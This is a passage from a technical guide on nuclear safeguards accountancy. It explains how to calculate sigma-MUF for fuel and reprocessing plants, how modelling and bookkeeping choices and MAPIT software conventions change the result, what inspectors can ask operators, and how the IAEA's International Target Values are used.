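The plant measures its 2,770 waste containers by their radiation instead of weighing and sampling them. Each measurement has a random error of 5.77 per cent, but the errors average out over so many containers.

Scrap and sludge account for 96 per cent of the random variance, although each inventory holds less than 5 per cent as much uranium as the year's input. Both materials are hard to sample and analyse. One sample of sludge has a random error of 4.18 per cent, compared with 0.0531 per cent for powder, and one analysis of either kind of scrap has an error of about 2.7 per cent. The staff also take only 48 or 60 samples of each.

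The systematic part depends on the signed totals:

| Method | Signed total (kg) | Relative systematic standard deviation | Effect on MUF (kg) | Variance (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder scale | +240,000 | 0.0439% | 105.4 | 11,101 |
| Powder analysis | +240,000 | 0.0571% | 137.0 | 18,780 |
| Pellet scale | −238,800 | 0.0175% | 41.8 | 1,746 |
| Pellet analysis | −238,800 | 0.0341% | 81.4 | 6,631 |
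| Waste radiation measurement | −1,200 | 4.62% | 55.4 | 3,074 |
| Scale for scrap and sludge | 0 | 0.167% | 0 | 0 |
| Sludge sampling | 0 | 0.444% | 0 | 0 |
| Scrap and sludge analysis | 0 | 0.896% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 41,332 |

Adding the random variance of 3,678 gives 45,010 kg². Sigma-MUF is 212 kg, or about 0.09 per cent of the input. The largest contributions are:

| Source | Variance (kg²) | Share |
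|---|---|---|
| Powder, systematic | 29,881 | 66.4% |
| Pellets, systematic | 8,377 | 18.6% |
| Scrap and sludge, random | 3,529 | 7.8% |
| Waste, systematic | 3,074 | 6.8% |
| All other random errors | 149 | 0.3% |

Croft and Burr call such a list an uncertainty budget and recommend it for finding which improvement would reduce sigma-MUF most. If the plant took and analysed ten samples per batch of powder instead of five, it would need 400 more samples a year and reduce sigma-MUF by less than 0.1 kg. Doubling the samples of scrap and sludge would take only 216 more and reduce it by about 4 kg. Halving the systematic error of the powder analysis would reduce sigma-MUF by 36 kg, to 176 kg, but would probably require a better standard or method.

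The waste contains 0.5 per cent of the uranium but contributes nearly 7 per cent of the variance, because the radiation measurement is much less accurate than weighing and chemical analysis.

### Why equal inventories cancel only the systematic error

The scrap analysis has the largest relative systematic error of any chemical analysis in the fuel plant, but that error adds nothing to sigma-MUF. If the analysis reads 0.896 per cent too high, it overstates the 11,200 kg of scrap and sludge in the beginning inventory by 100 kg. It overstates the 11,200 kg in the ending inventory a year later by the same amount, so the two errors cancel when one inventory is subtracted from the other.

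Random errors do not cancel in this way, because the staff take new samples at the second inventory and the new errors are unrelated to the old ones. If the first inventory was 40 kg too high by chance, the second may be too high, too low or about right. Subtracting one inventory from the other therefore adds their random variances, and the two inventories together contribute twice as much variance as one.

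Both effects appear in a single formula. If B and E are the amounts of one material in the beginning and ending inventories, each measured once, with relative standard deviations r for the random and s for the systematic error, then:

Var(B − E) = r² × (B² + E²) + s² × (B − E)²

Sandia National Laboratories' documentation derives the same result in expanded form, with the cancellation as a separate term, −2BEs². The systematic part disappears only if B equals E. If the fuel plant ended the year with half as much of each kind of scrap, the signed total would be 5,600 kg instead of zero, and the systematic errors of the scrap measurements would add 2,684 kg² to the variance. If it ended the year with no scrap, they would add 10,736 kg². Sigma-MUF would then rise to about 232 kg if nothing else changed, even though the random errors of the ending scrap inventory would be gone.

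So a plant that clears out its scrap can have a larger sigma-MUF for that year than one that leaves it in place. The plant had never known the amount of scrap to better than about 100 kg, but while the stock stayed the same, this error had no effect on MUF. Processing the scrap into accurately measured pellets brings the error into the balance. In the following year, with no scrap in either inventory, sigma-MUF would fall to about 204 kg.

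Cancellation also requires the systematic error to be the same in both inventories. Sandia's derivation assumes that no one recalibrates the instrument between them. The laboratory's simulation program, which Shoman describes in *MAPIT User's Guide* (2024), likewise changes the systematic error only at a new calibration.

### Other errors that cancel

Inputs and outputs can also share an error. According to Janssens-Maenhout and colleagues, systematic errors partly or fully cancel when a plant measures different entries in the balance with the same instrument and procedure. The fuel plant weighs powder and pellets on different scales. If it weighed both on one scale with a relative error of 0.0439 per cent, the signed total for that scale would be 240,000 − 238,800 = 1,200 kg, and the scale's effect on MUF would be 0.5 kg, compared with 105 kg for the powder scale alone.

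This works only if the error is proportional to weight. The powder containers hold 20 kg of uranium each and the pellet containers 5 kg, so pellets require about four times as many weighings. A shared scale that overstated the weight of every container by 1 g would add 12 kg to the inputs and 47.8 kg to the outputs, making MUF about 36 kg too low.

If a sealed container stays in the plant untouched for the whole period and the books carry the same measured value for it in both inventories, even its random error cancels, because there was only one measurement. Under the IAEA manual, accountants delete such items before calculating the variance. A container belongs in the calculation if the staff remeasure it at the end of the period and enter the new value in the books, because it then has two separate errors. It stays out if they use the new measurement only to check the old value.

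Croft and Burr use the term "active inventory" for the material that takes on new measurement uncertainty. Some American limits on the inventory difference are a percentage of this amount, so a plant cannot raise its limit by keeping a large store of old material.

Intermediate inventories also cancel when an accountant adds up the MUFs of several periods, because each enters the sum once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. The MUF for three years therefore depends only on the first and last inventories and on everything that entered or left in between. The errors in the receipts and shipments do not cancel, however. If the reprocessing plant repeated the same year three times with the same systematic errors, the random variance would triple but the systematic variance would grow ninefold, and sigma-MUF for the three years would be 7.3 kg. If each year had new systematic errors,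 it would be 4.5 kg.

The same reasoning applies to neighbouring areas. Adding the balances of all the plants in a country would cancel the transfers between them. According to the IAEA manual, this is simple in theory but hard in practice, because all the plants would have to take inventory at about the same time.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The variance formula for a sum is exact, however large the errors are. But most entries in a balance are products, such as weight times concentration, for which the manual uses an approximation.

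For example, 10 kg of powder with a uranium concentration of 0.880 contains 8.8 kg of uranium. If the weight and the concentration are both 1 per cent too high, the calculated amount is 10.1 × 0.8888 = 8.977 kg. Adding the two percentages gives almost the same result, 8.8 × 1.02 = 8.976 kg. The difference comes from the product of the two errors, which is tiny when both are small. If both were 50 per cent too high, the calculated amount would be 19.8 kg, while adding the percentages would give 17.6 kg.

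Adding the percentages is a first-order Taylor approximation. It replaces a curved relationship with a straight line near the measured values. For any quantity y that depends on two measurements, x₁ and x₂, the variance is then approximately:

Var(y) ≈ b₁² Var(x₁) + b₂² Var(x₂) + 2 b₁b₂ Cov(x₁, x₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the slopes, or how much y changes for a small change in each measurement. For a product of independent measurements, the formula reduces to adding the squares of their relative standard deviations, which is why the formula for a stratum adds the weighing, sampling and analysis terms.

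According to the IAEA manual, the approximation is adequate for most routine safeguards work if the relative errors are smaller than about 5 to 10 per cent. For larger errors, the manual recommends consulting a statistician. This limit is cautious for products. If two independent measurements each have a relative standard deviation of 10 per cent, the approximation omits only about 0.5 per cent of the variance of their product.

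Division is more troublesome because errors in the divisor affect the result asymmetrically. A divisor 10 per cent too low makes the result 11.1 per cent too high, while a divisor 10 per cent too high makes it 9.1 per cent too low. With errors of 50 per cent, the result is either 100 per cent too high or 33 per cent too low, and a single standard deviation no longer describes the spread well. Croft and Burr's rule of thumb for reciprocals is that the approximation gives a confidence interval accurate to about 10 per cent or better if the relative standard deviation is below 0.1.

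The errors for clean powder and pellets, a few hundredths of a per cent, are far below either limit. Those for waste are closer. The fuel plant's radiation measurement of waste has a random error of 5.77 per cent, and in the reprocessing plant the random error of 0.052 kg on a 0.25 kg waste batch is about 21 per cent. The approximation may have been poor when the volume, sampling and analytical errors were first combined into that figure. But this waste supplies only about 4 per cent of the variance of MUF, so even if its contribution were wrong by half, sigma-MUF would change by only about 1 per cent.

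When the errors are too large for the formula, an analyst can simulate them by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws an error for each measurement, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show the spread of the results. Measurements that share an error must use the same draw for it, or the simulation will leave out the covariances. Croft and Burr recommend the method as an alternative, but warn that it can also give misleading results when a calculation divides by a quantity with a large relative error. A few draws then put the divisor close to zero, and the enormous results dominate the calculated variance.

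## Modelling choices that change the answer

Two accountants can apply correct formulas to one plant's measurements for the same year and still report different values of sigma-MUF. The formulas depend on choices that the measurement records do not determine, such as how long to assume a systematic error lasts or which of two measurements to enter in the accounts.

### The mixed-oxide plant

The IAEA manual works through an example with all three kinds of error, for a plant that makes mixed uranium and plutonium fuel. Over a year the plant receives 1,536 kg of plutonium as oxide powder and ships 1,485 kg in pellets. It also sends 9 kg in dirty powder to another site for recovery and discards 0.4 kg in solid waste. Its inventory, mostly mixed oxide powder, contains 120.6 kg at the start of the year and 141.75 kg at the end.

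| Source | Random (kg²) | Short-term systematic (kg²) | Long-term systematic (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder scale | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.094 |
| Powder sampling and analysis | 0.197 | 1.329 | 1.156 |
| Pellet scale | 0.000 | 0 | 0.270 |
| Pellet sampling | 0.143 | 0 | 2.205 |
| Pellet analysis | 0.056 | 1.876 | 3.166 |
| Scrap, waste and mixed oxide powder | 0.054 | 0.142 | 0.029 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0.449 | 3.360 | 6.920 |

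The three totals add up to 10.729 kg², so sigma-MUF is 3.276 kg, or 0.21 per cent of the input. The amounts are nominal figures for calculating the variance. In a real balance, their MUF of 20.45 kg would be alarming because it is more than six times sigma-MUF.

### How often a systematic error changes

The systematic error of the powder analysis has a part that shifts during the year, partly because the laboratory recalibrates its instruments. This part has a relative standard deviation of 0.13 per cent and takes three values in the year, each of which affects 512 kg of plutonium. Its contribution to the variance of MUF is:

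0.0013² × (512² + 512² + 512²) = 1.33 kg²

If the same error had kept one value all year, the contribution would be three times as large:

0.0013² × 1,536² = 3.99 kg²

The analysis also has a long-term error of 0.07 per cent, which remains after every recalibration. An accountant has to decide how much of the total error to treat as long-term, and this choice changes sigma-MUF even though the uncertainty of any single batch stays the same.

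| Assumption about the powder analysis | Systematic variance from the analysis (kg²) | Sigma-MUF (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole error changes at each shift | 1.71 | 3.16 |
| Part of it changes (the manual's figures) | 2.49 | 3.28 |
| None of it changes | 5.14 | 3.66 |

Even a plant that recalibrates often would underestimate sigma-MUF by using the top row if the laboratory uses the same standard each time. If none of the plant's short-term errors changed during the year, sigma-MUF would be 4.12 kg.

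Changing equipment can have the same effect as recalibrating it. In one version of the example, the plant weighs 640 kg of plutonium on its powder scale, then replaces the scale with another of similar design and weighs the remaining 896 kg. The manual treats the replacement as a recalibration, which gives the short-term error two values. The random variance from weighing stays at 0.000192 kg² because random errors are independent whichever scale the staff use.

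Recalibration can also make sigma-MUF larger. The same analytical method is used for the mixed oxide powder and the dirty powder, and its short-term error is 0.20 per cent. The staff measure 116.1 kg of opening stock under one calibration, and 148.5 kg of closing stock and outgoing scrap under the next. The errors of the two calibrations are unrelated, so they contribute 0.142 kg² to the variance of MUF. Under a single calibration, the errors would mostly cancel and contribute 0.004 kg².

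That difference is trivial here because the stocks are small, but it would matter in the uranium fuel plant, where the systematic error of the scrap analysis cancels between two equal inventories. If the whole of that error took a new value between the inventories, sigma-MUF would rise from 212 to 255 kg. The operator of a plant with large, stable stocks therefore has a reason to measure both inventories under the same calibration, and an inspector has a reason to check that this was done.

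### A nominal factor in place of analysis

A plant can save laboratory work by multiplying the weight of its powder by a nominal factor, a fixed concentration taken from past averages or the chemical formula. In another version of the mixed-oxide example, using a factor of 0.875 kg of plutonium per kilogram of powder raises the plant's recorded input from 1,536 to 1,542 kg.

If the powder is not sampled or analysed, the random errors of sampling and analysis disappear, and so does the short-term error of the analysis. The only new error is the difference between the nominal factor and the true average concentration. It affects all the powder in the same direction, so it is a long-term systematic error. The manual assigns it a standard deviation of 0.25 per cent, which contributes 1,542² × 0.0025² = 14.86 kg² to the variance. When the powder was analysed, the long-term error of the analysis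 contributed 1.16 kg².

The manual gives a total variance of 22.66 kg² for this case, but its sum contains a slip. The random variance of the powder is now 0.000194 kg², from weighing alone, and the manual adds this figure where the random variance of the whole plant belongs. The plant's figure, which the manual calculates correctly a few lines earlier, is:

0.449122 − 0.197046 + 0.000194 = 0.252270 kg²

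| Variance (kg²) | With analysis | Factor of 0.875, as printed | Factor of 0.875, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.449 | 0.000 | 0.252 |
| Short-term systematic | 3.360 | 2.031 | 2.031 |
| Long-term systematic | 6.920 | 20.625 | 20.625 |
| Total | 10.729 | 22.656 | 22.908 |
| Sigma-MUF (kg) | 3.28 | 4.76 | 4.79 |

The slip changes sigma-MUF by less than 1 per cent because random errors contribute little to it in this plant. The effect would be larger in a balance where random errors dominate.

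The manual assigns the factor such a large error because the factor is known to be too high. Past data suggest a factor of 0.872, which reduces the recorded input to 1,536.71 kg and justifies a smaller error of 0.12 per cent. The manual's total variance with this factor, 11.20 kg², contains the same mistake. Correcting it gives 11.45 kg² and a sigma-MUF of 3.38 kg, only slightly more than with full analysis.

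Correcting the factor is much better than keeping 0.875 and widening sigma-MUF to allow for the bias. The uncorrected factor adds 5.3 kg to MUF every year, and the wider sigma-MUF makes a real loss of that size harder to notice. The manual also recommends correction over widening when the direction of the bias is known.

A nominal factor can give a smaller sigma-MUF than laboratory analysis because it avoids the laboratory's systematic errors. In this plant, it would do so if its error were below about 0.107 per cent, but that is difficult to show without analysing the powder. An accountant who treated the factor as exact would report a sigma-MUF of 2.84 kg, which would make the accounts look more precise even though the plant had stopped making a measurement.

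### Which measurements enter the books

Plants that handle uranium also calculate a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. They multiply the weight of uranium by its enrichment, the percentage that is uranium-235. A fuel plant usually does not change the enrichment of its uranium, but staff still measure the pellets to check that nobody has swapped them for less enriched ones. The operator then has two measured enrichments for the same uranium and must choose which to record.

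In the manual's uranium fuel plant, 120,000 kg of the uranium arrives with an enrichment of 3.25 per cent. Suppose the operator keeps this value in the books throughout the plant and uses later measurements only to verify it. By the end of the year, pellets, scrap and sludge recorded at the same value account for 119,100 kg of that uranium. An error in the 3.25 per cent therefore affects both sides of the balance and cancels except on the remaining 900 kg.

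If the operator instead books the plant's own measurement of the output, 3.257 per cent, the input has the error in the supplier's value and the output has an unrelated error, so the two no longer cancel. The manual calculates the uranium-235 balance under both practices. In the second case, the operator also books separate measurements of the inventories.

| Source of variance (kg² of uranium-235) | Later measurements only verify | Later measurements enter the books |
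|---|---|---|
| Weighing and uranium concentration | 33.30 | 33.30 |
| Enrichment, random | 0.08 | 12.05 |
| Enrichment, systematic | 2.34 | 76.61 |
| Total | 35.72 | 121.95 |
| Sigma-MUF (kg of uranium-235) | 5.98 | 11.04 |

Sigma-MUF nearly doubles between the two columns, although the instruments and the uranium are the same. The manual's figures also imply a uranium-235 MUF of −0.17 kg under the first practice and −7.16 kg under the second, so the bookkeeping choice alone makes the plant appear to gain 7 kg. The main cause is applying 3.257 instead of 3.25 per cent to 119,100 kg of uranium, which adds 8.3 kg of uranium-235 to the output and closing stock.

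Under the first practice, sigma-MUF is about 0.088 per cent of the input for both uranium and uranium-235. The manual concludes that, outside enrichment plants, accountants should concentrate on the element balance. If the element balance is under control, the isotope balance can go wrong only through mistakes in recording isotope values.

The manual advises booking a verification measurement only if it shows that the enrichment has really changed. This is sound advice for uranium that passes through unaltered, but the operator needs to decide in advance how large a difference counts as a real change. Otherwise, the operator could book only the measurements that bring MUF closer to zero. Some uranium needs a new measurement regardless of the rule. For example, the plant ships pellets at 2.87 per cent enrichment but receives no uranium at that enrichment, so it has no supplier's value to keep.

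### Material that stays where it is

The way the books record an old container also determines whether it belongs in the calculation. If they use a single measured value for it on both sides of the balance, the accountant has to remove it before applying the formulas, which would otherwise treat the two entries as separate measurements.

Suppose the mixed-oxide plant also has a store of 3,072 kg of plutonium oxide, twice its yearly input, in sealed cans that nobody touches all year. The store has no effect on MUF, and sigma-MUF is still 3.28 kg. If the accountant forgets to remove the cans from the calculation, and the opening stock is assigned to the year's first calibration and the closing stock to its last, sigma-MUF doubles to 6.6 kg. Nearly all the increase comes from the short-term error of the analysis, which the calculation applies to the 3,072 kg twice, as though the error had changed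 between the opening and closing inventories.

American rules require the same deletion. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, defines active inventory as the sum of additions, removals and both inventories after removing these repeated values. A rule on FindLaw requires operators of one class of plants to investigate and report any standard error of the inventory difference (the American name for sigma-MUF) above 0.125 per cent of active inventory.

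The mixed-oxide plant's active inventory is 3,293 kg, so if this rule applied to it, the limit would be 4.12 kg. The plant would pass with the manual's original figures, exceed the limit very slightly if its short-term errors lasted all year, and fail clearly with the factor of 0.875. Counting the idle store in both inventories would raise the limit to 11.8 kg.

### What the software assumes

Accountants usually do the arithmetic with a program, which has its own conventions. MAPIT, the simulation program from Sandia National Laboratories, differs from the manual in four ways that can change sigma-MUF substantially.

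The largest difference is in the random errors. As Shoman explains in the user's guide, MAPIT applies the random error to the total flow for the period, as though the plant had measured it only once, unless the user adjusts the entry. For one container of plutonium oxide, weighed, sampled and analysed once, the combined random error is 0.40 per cent. If the user enters that figure, MAPIT's formula gives the powder a random variance of 37.9 kg², while the manual's gives 0.197 kg². If the user did the same for every stratum in the plant, the random variance would be 236.5 kg² instead of 0.449 kg², and sigma-MUF would rise to 15.7 kg even with the manual's systematic errors.

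A user can match the manual's result for the powder by entering about 0.029 per cent, the random error of the year's total. But MAPIT also uses this entry to simulate the individual measurements, drawing a new random error at every time step, so the smaller value that corrects the calculated sigma-MUF makes the simulated measurements too precise. This hardly matters in a plant where systematic errors dominate.

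Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 2*, a tutorial for the program, sets every random and systematic error at 3 per cent. For a steady flow recorded 400 times in a period, the random errors in the simulated total would average out to about 0.15 per cent, and the total would scatter by about 3.0 per cent. The formula gives an uncertainty of 4.2 per cent for the flow, about 1.4 times the scatter in the simulation.

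In the tutorial, reducing the errors on the arriving cylinders and the finished fuel pins to 1 per cent lowers sigma-MUF from about 600 to 210 kg of uranium. This drop implies that these two flows contributed about 99 per cent of the original variance. The tutorial is right about which measurements to improve, even if both values of sigma-MUF are too high.

MAPIT's code also omits the cancellation between opening and closing inventories. Sandia National Laboratories describes the result as more conservative and closer to current practice. Without the cancellation, the scrap and sludge in the uranium fuel plant would add 11,900 kg² to the variance, and sigma-MUF would be 239 kg instead of 212 kg. The higher value is conservative for a designer who wants to know whether a plant will stay below a limit, but not for an inspector, because it makes a suspicious MUF look ordinary.

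The program's formula treats inputs and outputs as uncorrelated, whereas the manual sums the signed amounts measured by each method before squaring. Suppose the powder and pellet analyses in the mixed-oxide plant shared an error of 0.07 per cent from a common standard. This error would contribute 0.001 kg² to the variance under the manual's rule, but 2.23 kg² if the two analyses were treated as unrelated.

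MAPIT assumes that the opening inventory of the first period is zero. This suits a simulation of a plant that starts empty, but leaves out part of the uncertainty for a plant that already holds material. The treatment of calibration depends on the version. In the version described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Error model*, MAPIT applies one systematic error to the whole data set unless the user divides the data by hand. The version in the tutorial has a setting for the calibration period, but the tutorial tells users to leave it at its default of "None".

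### Questions for the operator

An inspector who receives only the final sigma-MUF cannot tell which of these choices produced it. The inspector should first request a list of the variance contributions by method and kind of error, with the amounts of material used to calculate them. Checking the list need not take long. In the mixed-oxide plant, five systematic terms from the powder analysis, the pellet analysis and the pellet sampling make up 91 per cent of the variance. An inspector can recompute these terms on one sheet of paper and then check that the total includes every stratum.

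The other questions are more specific:

- What evidence shows how long each systematic error lasts? Repeated measurements of a standard, plotted by date, are better evidence than a recalibration log.
- Where did each concentration factor come from, and when did the laboratory last compare it with fresh analyses? A factor without a stated error needs one.
- Which measurements does the operator book, and who set the rule? The inspector can look for batches where the operator departed from it.
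- Which containers did the accountant delete? Their identity numbers and recorded values should match in both places where they appeared.
- Did the user enter random errors for single measurements or for the period's total, and does the program let shared errors cancel?

The inspector can check whether a program cancels systematic errors shared by the opening and closing inventories by asking the operator to run it with equal inventories, no flows, no random error and one unchanged systematic error. The correct sigma-MUF is zero. A program that omits the cancellation gives about 1.4 times the uncertainty of one inventory.

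Some problems will not appear in any calculation. The manual mentions a liquid waste sampler that usually takes representative samples, but not during process upsets. The inspector can ask how many upsets occurred during the year and what the operator assumed about the waste from each.

Past MUFs from well-run plants of the same type provide an outside check, although such comparisons are hard to make objectively, according to the manual. Those MUFs also include the effects of holdup and recording mistakes, so the operator's sigma-MUF may still be right if they scatter somewhat more widely than it predicts. If they scatter much less, the operator has probably overstated the measurement errors.

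## The IAEA's International Target Values

A new plant has no past MUFs and few repeated measurements of its standards. Its accountant can still calculate a first sigma-MUF from the International Target Values (ITVs), which the IAEA publishes for the common methods of measuring nuclear material. At an older plant, inspectors can compare the operator's stated errors with these values.

The current edition is the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (technical report STR-368 Revision 1.1, 2022). For each combination of method and material, it lists a random and a systematic relative standard deviation for a single determination, meaning one weighing, one analysis of one sample, or one radiation measurement of one item. The accountant still has to calculate the uncertainty of a year's total from the number of measurements.

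### Achievable, but neither ideal nor compulsory

According to the IAEA, a typical plant laboratory and inspectors in the field should be able to achieve the target values under normal working conditions. A laboratory could do better under ideal conditions.

The IAEA calls the ITVs a "motivating goal" and a reference for laboratories and inspectors. Mayer, Aregbe and colleagues (2009) go a little further, describing them as values for laboratories to strive for and for safeguards authorities to use as a "reasonable (minimum) requirement". The ITVs are not legal limits, but safeguards agreements already oblige operators to match the latest international standards of measurement, and the ITVs are the most obvious place to look for such standards. An operator who misses a target value by a wide margin should expect to explain why.

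The IAEA starts with more than 30 years of its own records, which pair operators' declared values with inspectors' measurements of the same items. Its analysts estimate the random and systematic errors from the differences, and outside experts then review the estimates and agree on final values. The method is meant to capture every source of error, including unidentified ones.

When there are too few records, experts can propose a "prospective" value from technical knowledge or experiments. For example, the values for two newer neutron detectors for fresh fuel assemblies come from a limited number of field-test measurements. An accountant should trust such a value less until the IAEA has enough paired data to check it.

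### From a European list to a continuous review

In the 1970s, the IAEA set an expected uncertainty for the whole balance of each type of plant, but a single figure for a plant does not show how good its scale or its plutonium analysis should be. The European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA) began to address this in 1979, when its working group on destructive analysis presented a list of target values to the IAEA and to Euratom, which runs safeguards in the European Union. In destructive analysis, chemists use up a small sample to measure it.

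The group revised the list in 1983 after consulting plant laboratories and safeguards organisations. *1983 Target Values for uncertainty components in fissile element and isotope assay* (1984) says the revised list came out of several years of discussion. The 1988 edition added values for the random error of sampling.

In the same year, an advisory group recommended that the IAEA seek expert advice on international measurement standards. The experts who met in 1991 took the ESARDA list as their model but added weighing, tank volumes and non-destructive assay, which measures an item by its radiation without taking a sample. The IAEA published the first ITVs in 1993, followed by editions for 2000 and 2010. The next edition began as the "ITV-2020" project and came out in September 2022.

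By then, the experts had proposed ending the ten-year cycle. *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) describes the continuous review that replaced it. The IAEA can now change a value or add a method whenever needed, with help from a website and a network of more than 100 experts. No edition after Revision 1.1 appears to have come out by October 2026. But individual values may change between editions, so an accountant should record each value with its date.

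Revision 1.1 is also unfinished. The appendix on how to use the tables contains only the words "In preparation", and so does the glossary. In the table for measuring the total mass of uranium-235 or plutonium by gamma rays, only one row has values.

### Values for common measurements

The values below are relative standard deviations in per cent. The total is the square root of the sum of the two squares.

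| Measurement | Random (%) | Systematic (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic balance, up to 20 kg | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Platform scale, up to 15,000 kg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Volume of accountability tank, new large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Volume of accountability tank, older plant | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Volume of process tank, dilute solution | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Sampling of plutonium oxide | 0.1 | not defined | none given |
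| Sampling of reprocessing input solution | 0.3 | 0.2 | none given |
| Sampling of dirty mixed-oxide scrap | 10 | not defined | none given |
| Plutonium by isotope dilution, glove box, undiluted | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Plutonium by isotope dilution, hot cell, undiluted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Plutonium by isotope dilution, hot cell, diluted | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Plutonium in spent fuel solution, by X-rays | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
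| Plutonium oxide can, neutron counter | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Plutonium in a waste drum, neutron counter | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |

An accountability tank is a tank where a plant measures solution for its accounts. The difference between old and new tanks comes from their design and calibration, because engineers did not design the older ones for accurate volume measurement.

Three of the rows are for isotope dilution mass spectrometry. A chemist adds a known amount of a rare isotope, such as plutonium-242, to the sample. This added material is called the spike. A mass spectrometer then measures the ratio of isotopes in the mixture. If the sample had no plutonium-242 of its own and the mixture has three atoms of plutonium-239 for each atom of plutonium-242, the sample contained three times as many plutonium-239 atoms as the chemist added of plutonium-242. The errors are larger if the chemist has to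 dilute the sample or the spike first. They are also larger in a hot cell, a shielded room where staff handle highly radioactive material by remote control, than in a glove box.

The neutron counter measures the plutonium in a can without opening it. Some plutonium isotopes fission spontaneously and release several neutrons at almost the same moment, so the counter counts neutrons that arrive together. This method is much quicker than sampling and analysis, but the target value for its systematic error is five times that for isotope dilution in a glove box.

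Each value comes with conditions. The balance values apply only when the item's gross weight is between half and all of the scale's capacity. For a 10 kg item on a 20 kg balance, 0.02 per cent is 2 g. For a 200 g item it would be 0.04 g, which the scale cannot achieve if its error stays at 2 g. A scale hanging from a crane outdoors may have twice the listed error. The X-ray values for spent fuel solution assume 150 to 250 g of uranium per litre, 80 to 150 times as much uranium as plutonium, and three measurements of at least 1,000 seconds each.

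### One total or two components

The column of totals came out of an argument in 2010. By then, many safeguards laboratories had adopted the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), an international standard for reporting measurement results. Under the GUM, a laboratory writes an equation relating its result to every quantity that affects it, estimates the uncertainty of each quantity, and combines these into one uncertainty for the result.

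This approach works well for finding weak points in a measurement. Alique, Aregbe and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical error model-based and GUM-based analysis of measurement uncertainties in nuclear safeguards*, describe a workshop at an American national laboratory where staff applied it to their measurement of a plutonium storage tank. The procedure let them place the detector 76 cm from the tank, give or take 3 cm. After about half an hour, they found that this distance accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the uncertainty in the result, which surprised the technicians.

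At the meeting on the 2010 edition, some participants asked why the ITVs still listed random and systematic errors separately when the GUM required only one figure. The question is fair for someone who receives a single result. An analysis with a random error of 0.3 per cent and a systematic error of 0.2 per cent has a total uncertainty of 0.36 per cent, and swapping the two errors would not change the total.

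The IAEA's evaluators, who assess whole material balances, replied that they have to add up many results, and that random and systematic errors combine differently in a sum. As a compromise, the participants agreed to keep both components in the tables and add a third column, headed "ITV", for the total.

The two groups then spent several years working out what they actually disagreed about. *IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation* (2014), a talk at an IAEA symposium, traced the evaluators' methods and vocabulary to the 1970s and 1980s, before the GUM existed. The 2022 paper by Alique and colleagues came out of these exchanges and attributes part of the disagreement to terminology. Statisticians say "standard deviation of the measurement error" where laboratories say "standard uncertainty". The word "bias" causes more trouble because the two groups use it for different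 things. Laboratories mean an offset from a reference value, with no particular time attached, that staff should remove or correct. Evaluators mean the part of the error that persists over the long run, as opposed to the part that changes from one inspection to the next.

Alique and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other, and the IAEA adds that they have been proved mathematically equivalent. Their results can still differ in practice, because a laboratory's calculation includes only the error sources its staff have thought of, while a comparison of real results also picks up the others, which some specialists call "dark uncertainty". For one method of measuring uranium enrichment by gamma rays, calculations from known causes gave a random error ranging from less than 0.5 to roughly 1 per cent, while a comparison of results for drums of uranium oxide gave 1.81 per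 cent.

The total column is useful for judging a single result. Organisers of proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples of known composition, have used the 2010 totals this way. One American programme compared the results of 23 laboratories with those totals in 2011. But an accountant adding up a balance should ignore the total column.

### A hundred equal batches

Suppose that an older reprocessing plant measures 100 equal batches of solution in one accountability tank. The target values for the volume are 0.3 per cent random and 0.2 per cent systematic. If the systematic error stays the same all year, the relative standard deviation of the summed volume is:

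√(0.3²/100 + 0.2²) = √(0.0009 + 0.04) = 0.20 per cent

An accountant who had only the total of 0.36 per cent might treat it as a random error:

0.36 ÷ √100 = 0.036 per cent

This is less than a fifth of the correct figure. If each batch contained 10 kg of plutonium, the volume measurements would contribute an uncertainty of 2.0 kg to the year's 1,000 kg, while the accountant would report 0.36 kg. Treating the total as entirely systematic would give 3.6 kg, which is too high. The total alone cannot show which figure is right, and the gap grows with the number of batches:

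| Number of batches | Correct uncertainty of the sum (%) | Total treated as random (%) | Total treated as systematic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.011 | 0.36 |

Two neutron methods in the IAEA's tables have the same total uncertainty for a single item, 3.2 per cent. The first, for complete mixed-oxide fuel assemblies, has a random error of 1 per cent and a systematic error of 3 per cent. The second, for mixed oxide with less than 10 per cent plutonium, has a random error of 3 per cent and a systematic error of 1 per cent. For the sum of 100 equal items, the uncertainty is 3.0 per cent with the first method and 1.0 per cent with the second.

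Even with both the random and systematic components, a reader cannot tell how long the systematic error lasts. The IAEA's description of the X-ray methods calls this error "short-term systematic". If the tank's systematic error changed after every 25 batches, the uncertainty of the sum would be 0.10 per cent instead of 0.20 per cent.

The tables have no column for a long-term systematic error. In the model Alique and colleagues describe, evaluators treat that error as a fixed unknown amount, so it has no standard deviation, whereas in the older IAEA manual it has one. An accountant who uses ITVs must therefore choose how long to treat the systematic error as constant. Treating it as constant for the whole balance period is safer for material on one side of the balance.

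### From target values to one stratum

In the IAEA manual's mixed-oxide plant, staff weigh 768 containers of powder holding 1,536 kg of plutonium and take 96 samples. Suppose that they analyse each sample once by isotope dilution in a glove box, without diluting it, and that each systematic error lasts all year. Combining the target values with the formula for a stratum gives:

| Step | Random (%) | Systematic (%) | Number | Random variance (kg²) | Systematic variance (kg²) |
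|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 768 | 0.0001 | 0.094 |
| Sampling | 0.1 | not defined | 96 | 0.025 | unknown |
| Analysis | 0.15 | 0.1 | 96 | 0.055 | 2.359 |
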